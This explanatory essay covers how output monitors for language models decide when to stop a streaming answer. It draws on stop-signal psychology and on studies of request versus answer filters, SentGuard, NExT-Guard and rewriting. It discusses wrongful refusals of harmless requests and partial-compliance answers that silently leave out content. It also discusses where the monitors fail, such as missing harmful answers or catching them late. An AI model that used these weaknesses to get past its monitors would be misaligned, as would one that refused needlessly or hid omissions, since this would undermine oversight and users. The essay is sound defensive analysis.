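Researchers have to infer how long stopping takes, because a successful stop produces no response to measure. In an example from *Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control*, people fail to stop on half of the trials with a stop signal, and half of their ordinary responses take less than 300 milliseconds. The stop process must therefore finish at about 300 milliseconds. If the signal comes at 100 milliseconds on average, stopping takes about 200 milliseconds.

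*Stopping eyes and hands* explains that the later the signal comes, the more likely the action is to go ahead. As a made-up example, suppose go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 300 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100, and the stopping time is 200 milliseconds. People would then fail to stop 16% of the time if the signal appeared with the arrow, 50% if it came 100 milliseconds later and 84% if it came 200 milliseconds later. *Has stopping stopped made sense?* cautions that the stopping time is an indirect estimate of an abstract process, not the speed of a particular brain mechanism.

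People sometimes press the key even when the stop signal appears at the same moment as the arrow. Verbruggen and colleagues take this as a sign that the stop process never started on those trials. They also warn that people start waiting for the signal if it comes too often, so they recommend using it on only a quarter of trials.

By inference, software that guards a language model similarly races against the dangerous part of an answer. It can lose because it detects the harm too late or never detects it, and a faster check helps only in the first case. But an answer reaches the user gradually, so a late stop can still prevent part of the harm, unlike a late attempt to cancel a key press.

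The drawbacks of refusing also change as the answer grows. A model that refuses early may reject a harmless request that only looks dangerous. If it refuses late, it may already have revealed something dangerous, and the computation used on the abandoned text is wasted. If a reset marker then clears that text from the screen, the user loses something they were reading but can still remember what they read.

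### Checking the request or the answer

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares filters that block requests with filters that block finished answers. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from safe to severe. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them, and people labelled the prompts and answers. The researchers then worked out what a user would have seen with Microsoft's content filter in each position. A second test used a different filter and 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection. GPT-5 answered these prompts, and language models supplied the labels.

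They counted an outcome as useful if the user saw a harmless and relevant answer:

| What the filter checks | Useful, written prompts | Harmful answer shown | Useful, ToxicChat | Harmful answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.0% | 3.68% | – | – |
| Request | 47.8% | 1.28% | 84.3% | 0.28% |
| Answer | 85.7% | 2.40% | 92.6% | 0.62% |
| Both | 45.8% | 0.96% | 83.2% | 0.19% |

Moving the filter from the request to the answer produced 473 more useful outcomes on the written prompts and let through 14 more harmful answers, or about 34 useful outcomes for each extra harmful answer. On ToxicChat, the ratio was about 25 to 1. An operator who considers one harmful answer worse than losing 34 useful outcomes would do better to check requests, at least for traffic like this. A harmful answer might be that bad if it contained instructions for a weapon rather than an insult.

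Operators who don't want to assign a numerical weight to harm can cap it instead, as Hu and colleagues do, and choose the most useful design that stays under the cap. On the written prompts, that design is checking answers if the cap is 2.4% or more, and checking requests if it is 1.28% or slightly more. No design stays below 0.96%.

Hu and colleagues think checking answers works well because modern models already handle most harmful requests safely, so the filter only has to catch the rest. But part of the difference between checking answers and filtering requests comes from how they measure usefulness. They count a refusal as useful if it addresses the particular request, which a filter's stock message doesn't do. Some of the usefulness lost to request filtering therefore came from replacing good refusals with stock messages rather than from blocking harmless requests.

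The answer filter also failed to flag 30 of the 46 harmful answers to the written prompts. It read each answer only after it was complete, so the software would have to either make the user wait for the whole answer or show the answer unchecked and perhaps take it back.

### How users react to a refusal

How bad a wrong refusal is depends partly on how the model words it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people in the United States rate eight answers each. Each request came with a motive for participants to imagine. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The answer was either complete or one of four kinds of refusal: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of something safer, or "partial compliance", which gives general information without details anyone could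 act on.

All four kinds of refusal lowered people's ratings compared with a complete answer. Flat refusals lowered them the most. Partial compliance lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the system again by less than half as much. The motive people imagined had very little effect, and they preferred complete answers even when playing someone malicious. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to which requests a model should refuse, though it may help in choosing how to refuse them.

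Partial compliance has a drawback that these ratings may not reflect. People rated it as more transparent than a flat refusal, even though, by design, the response never says that anything has been left out. Someone with a legitimate need might act on a vague answer without realising that the important part is missing.

Zheng and colleagues examined nine language models and found that they used partial compliance less often than other refusals. One reason may be that reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it lowest. The study did not test answers that stop or disappear midway, so it doesn't directly measure how much a visible late reversal bothers people.

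### A simple rule for stopping

The following rule combines these costs. It is only an illustration, and none of these studies tested it. Let p be the probability that an answer is harmful, H the harm that stopping now would still prevent, and F the cost of stopping a harmless answer. Stopping is better than letting the answer finish when

p × H > (1 − p) × F

which simplifies to

p > F / (F + H)

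Suppose a harmful answer does 10 units of harm, spread evenly over its length, and wrongly stopping a harmless answer does 1 unit. After a tenth of the answer, stopping can still prevent 9 units of harm (H), so the software should stop if the probability that the answer is harmful (p) is above 0.1. After nine-tenths, H is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A late stop requires much stronger evidence because it can prevent less harm.

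That conclusion depends on both assumptions. If the software leaves the existing text on the screen, a wrong stop costs the user only the part they haven't seen, so F shrinks as the answer grows. The harm may also be concentrated in one place, such as a quantity given in the last line after a page of harmless background. The table shows the threshold in each case:

| Share of answer shown | Harm spread evenly, F fixed | Harm spread evenly, F shrinks | All harm at the end, F fixed | All harm at the end, F shrinks |
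|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 50% | 17% | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 9% | 1% |

When harm is spread evenly through the answer and F shrinks at the same rate as the harm still preventable, the threshold stays constant, and Any-Depth Alignment's use of one threshold at every depth would be correct. When the dangerous detail comes last, a late stop before that detail prevents as much harm as an early one and may do less damage if it is mistaken, so the software should stop on weaker evidence as the answer goes on. When the dangerous detail comes first, stopping after it prevents no harm.

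The rule also ignores the value of waiting, because it compares stopping now with never stopping. Suppose p is 0.2, H is 9 and F is 1, and the next sentence will reveal for certain whether the answer is harmful. If it is harmful, that sentence does 1 unit of harm. The expected costs are

stop now: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

never stop: 0.2 × 9 = 1.8

wait one sentence, then decide: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

The rule recommends stopping now, but waiting would lead to only a quarter as much loss. If the next sentence contained all the remaining harm, waiting would be as bad as never stopping. Similarly, adding up a classifier's scores over several tokens makes sense only if the extra evidence is worth the text that gets through in the meantime.

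### Holding back one sentence

Software can avoid much of this risk by delaying what the user sees. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds each sentence in a buffer until a separate 4-billion-parameter model has checked the answer up to that point. The guarded model writes the next sentence in the meantime, so the display stays about one sentence behind.

Checking an answer as the model writes it adds little delay. In a simulation based on recorded answers, each check took 36 milliseconds and the average answer had 16 short segments, so pausing the guarded model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Running the checks alongside the writing added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because each check finished before the next segment did. At 320 tokens per second, the checks fell slightly behind and the delay rose to about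 100 milliseconds. The user also sees nothing until the first sentence is complete.

The table shows how early SentGuard stopped harmful answers and how much writing this saved compared with letting each answer finish:

| Test set | Caught within two sentences | Harmless answers stopped | Share of harmful answer read before stopping | Tokens saved, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 7.9% | 27% | 64 |
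| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 15.2% | 19% | 90 |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 4.6% | 7% | 253 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 4.5% | 5% | 451 |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 4.8% | 9% | 164 |
| Average | 90.5% | 7.4% | 13% | 204 |

(The 4.8% follows from the average that Yu and colleagues report. The last two averages weight the five sets equally.)

Much of the early detection comes from training on incomplete answers. When Yu and colleagues trained the checker only on complete answers, it caught 61.3% of WildGuardTest's harmful answers within two sentences, down from 88.7%.

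A false alarm rate of 7.4% would be a serious problem if it carried over to ordinary use. Suppose one answer in 100 is harmful. Of 10,000 answers, the system would correctly stop about 91 harmful ones within two sentences and wrongly stop 734 harmless ones, so only 11% of the answers it stopped would be harmful. Under the simple rule, 11% barely justifies stopping if H is 9 and F is 1. Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms, because some of these test sets contain harmless answers to requests that look dangerous.

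These figures also don't show whether SentGuard stopped an answer before it turned harmful. An answer that turns harmful in its fifth sentence counts as caught if SentGuard stops it after the first.

### Stopping where the harm begins

Fang and colleagues studied that timing in their work on NExT-Guard. Their system starts with an existing model that classifies finished answers, and uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break its hidden states into features like those that researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It then scores each feature by how well it separates harmful conversations from harmless ones:

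feature score = (average when harmful − average when harmless) / (spread when harmful + spread when harmless)

The spreads are standard deviations. If a feature averages 5 in harmful conversations and 1 in harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, its score is 2. The system typically keeps the 32 highest-scoring features. At each token, it multiplies each feature's activity by its score, adds the results, and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold. It needs harmfulness labels only for whole conversations, not for individual words.

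NExT-Guard had an average F1 score of 84.3 out of 100 on three sets of answers, compared with 77.0 for the best rival streaming system. The lead came from one set, Safe-RLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the rival scored 63.7. The rival did better on BeaverTails.

On the 300 answers where Qwen3Guard and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop too early, NExT-Guard stopped closer to the human-marked onsets. As a share of answer length, its stopping points were distributed similarly to the onsets and peaked at nearly the same place.

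A system's stopping points can have the same distribution as the points where harm begins, even if the system stops at the wrong place in each answer. If harm began at 20% of one answer and 60% of another, a system that stopped at 60% of the first and 20% of the second would produce the same distribution. Measuring the gap between where harm begins and where the system stops in each answer would be a better test.

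Stopping exactly where the harm begins may also not be ideal. All 300 answers contained harm, so stopping one of them early prevented more harm and wronged nobody. Stopping too early is a problem for harmless answers that begin the same way, but the comparison didn't include any. A system that stops at the first harmful word also lets that word through unless the software holds some text back.

### Alternatives to stopping

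Hu and colleagues tested a system in which a small model rewrites a flagged answer and the filter checks it again, instead of blocking it outright. On the written prompts, users saw new versions of 117 of the 120 answers the filter had blocked, and human reviewers judged every one safe and relevant. Useful outcomes rose from 85.7% to 95.0%. The number of harmful answers shown stayed at 30, since rewriting can't fix an answer that the filter never flags. On ToxicChat, useful outcomes rose from 92.6% to 96.0%.

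Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 rewritten answers and found that 72 still declined the request, usually with some explanation or a safer suggestion. The other 37 gave real content but were shorter, averaging 248 words instead of 382. Some answers on topics close to self-harm omitted information about crisis support, which is a serious loss for the person asking.

Rewriting also takes time. In Microsoft's setup, choosing the kind of rewrite with small probes and then generating it took about half a second on average. Using a language model to make that choice raised the total to 13.8 seconds. Neither figure includes the time needed to write and check the original answer.

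Hu and colleagues compare their method to safe completions, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. This approach trains the model itself to help with the harmless part of a request and withhold the harmful detail. A late reversal is then less necessary, because the model can leave out the dangerous part from the start. But the model presumably has to recognise that part before writing it, which is difficult with a disguised request like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku decoded in its answer.

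An operator can also pass a suspicious request to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This could make a false alarm less serious, because the user still gets an answer. Under the simple rule, if F fell from 1 to 0.5 while H stayed at 9, the threshold would drop from 10% to about 5%, so the operator could act on weaker suspicions. However, the weaker model may still give a harmful answer, so a transfer would usually prevent less harm than a refusal.

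### Actions that can't be undone

An agent, a model that acts through other software, can do harm before its answer is complete. Hu and colleagues warn that a filter on the final answer can't prevent actions the agent has already taken, and say that agents may need checks on the request or on each action. If an agent has already sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file, stopping it prevents only further actions.

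Such an action resembles the key press in the stop-signal task more than a reaching hand, but the software can hold a proposed command for as long as a check takes, which no one can do with a finger already on its way to a key. Under the simple rule, the threshold should depend on the action. With F at 1, a command that could do 99 units of lasting harm should not run if the chance of harm is above 1%. For a command that could do only 1 unit of harm, such as one that is easy to undo, the threshold is 50%.
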